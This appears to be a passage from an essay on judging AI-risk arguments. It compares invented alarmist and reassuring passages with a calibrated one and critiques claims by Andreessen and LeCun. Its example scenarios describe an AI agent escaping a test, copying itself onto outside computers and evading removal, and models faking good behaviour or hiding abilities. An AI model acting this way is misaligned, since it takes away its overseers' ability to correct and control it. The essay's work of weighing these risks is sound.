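> (1) This summer an AI agent broke out of a test after its operators had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the Internet. (2) There is perhaps a 30% chance that by 2030 an agent will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a month. (3) If one does, there is perhaps a 10% chance that people will fail to remove it and lose control of systems they depend on, so the chance of both is about 3%. (4) More probably, someone will notice the stolen computing power and shut the copy down. (5) If the next two generations of models can't copy themselves even with safeguards off, the 30% should fall to 10%. (6) If copies do escape but security teams remove them all within a day, the 10% in (3) should fall to 2%. (7) A 3% risk justifies paying for outside tests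 before each release, but it doesn't justify telling people they are going to die.

Both passages begin with a true statement. The anxious version leaves out the missing safeguards and the open route to the Internet.

Line 2 of the anxious passage is reasonable, since an agent could copy itself. Line 3 then treats that possibility as a fact and uses "will" for three more events: failing to switch off an AI, losing the power grid and losing control of weapons. These events are separate, and the passage gives no reason to expect any of them. Lines 2 and 3 of the second passage give separate numbers for the escape and the failure to contain it, so a reader who doubts only one can change that number. Line 4 describes what is likely to happen instead.

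Line 4 of the anxious passage counts good behavior as a reason for suspicion. That suspicion has some basis, because a capable model could fake good behavior. Lines 5 and 6 of the second passage partly avoid this problem because they are about what models are *able* to do and how quickly people catch them, although a model might also hide an ability.

The rest of the anxious passage contains no evidence. The writer demands proof that nobody could give about any future event (line 5), substitutes the stakes for the probability (line 6), and moves on to a new danger before settling anything about the old one (line 7). Terrorists may well be a serious danger, but that risk needs a separate estimate. The 3% in the second passage covers only one route to disaster, not the total risk.

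The second passage could still be wrong. Its estimates of 30% and 10% need supporting reasons, and someone with different evidence might choose 60% and 50%, which would give a result of 30% instead of 3% without any anxious elaboration. If those higher figures were well supported, a writer who used them would be right to sound alarmed.

### A reassuring passage

The same tests work on a passage, also invented, that is meant to calm people down.

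> (1) People panicked about electricity and the Internet too, and both turned out fine. (2) AI is a tool, and people will always control it. (3) When a model breaks the rules in a test, that shows the tests are working, and when it follows them, that shows the training is working. (4) Nobody has proved that a superintelligence could take over. (5) If a dangerous AI does appear, good AI will stop it. (6) Besides, AI is going to cure cancer, so we shouldn't slow down.

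Line 1 relies on two chosen examples. Line 2 turns "people can control it" into "people will always control it". Andreessen does much the same when he writes that people own and control AI "like any other technology". In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen also promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Andreessen gives AI human virtues when describing its benefits but treats it as only code when someone asks about its dangers.

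Line 3 treats every result as good news. When a model breaks a rule during a test, that can show the test works and still be a bad sign about the model. Line 4 treats a lack of proof as safety, and line 6 substitutes the size of the benefits for the probability of harm. Andreessen calls developing AI a "moral obligation", but he still needs to estimate the risk, because a cure for cancer would justify a small risk more easily than a large one.

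The passage stops at the first comforting answer, which is the opposite mistake from searching forever. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post that likens extreme fears of AI to several psychiatric disorders, also stops too early. It ends by suggesting that the greatest danger may be our own tendency to catastrophize, without having examined how AI systems get their goals.

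Line 5 is the most promising because LeCun has given reasons for something like it. According to Koçak and colleagues, he expects people to have personal AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and those assistants to block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail. He adds that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

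People can check these claims. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent, but a hostile AI might need to deceive an official with access to weapons only once. Breakthroughs that spread quickly also reach attackers. A better version of line 5 would therefore give the share of attacks that assistants stop in tests, including attacks by models more capable than the assistants, and the level below which its author would start to worry.
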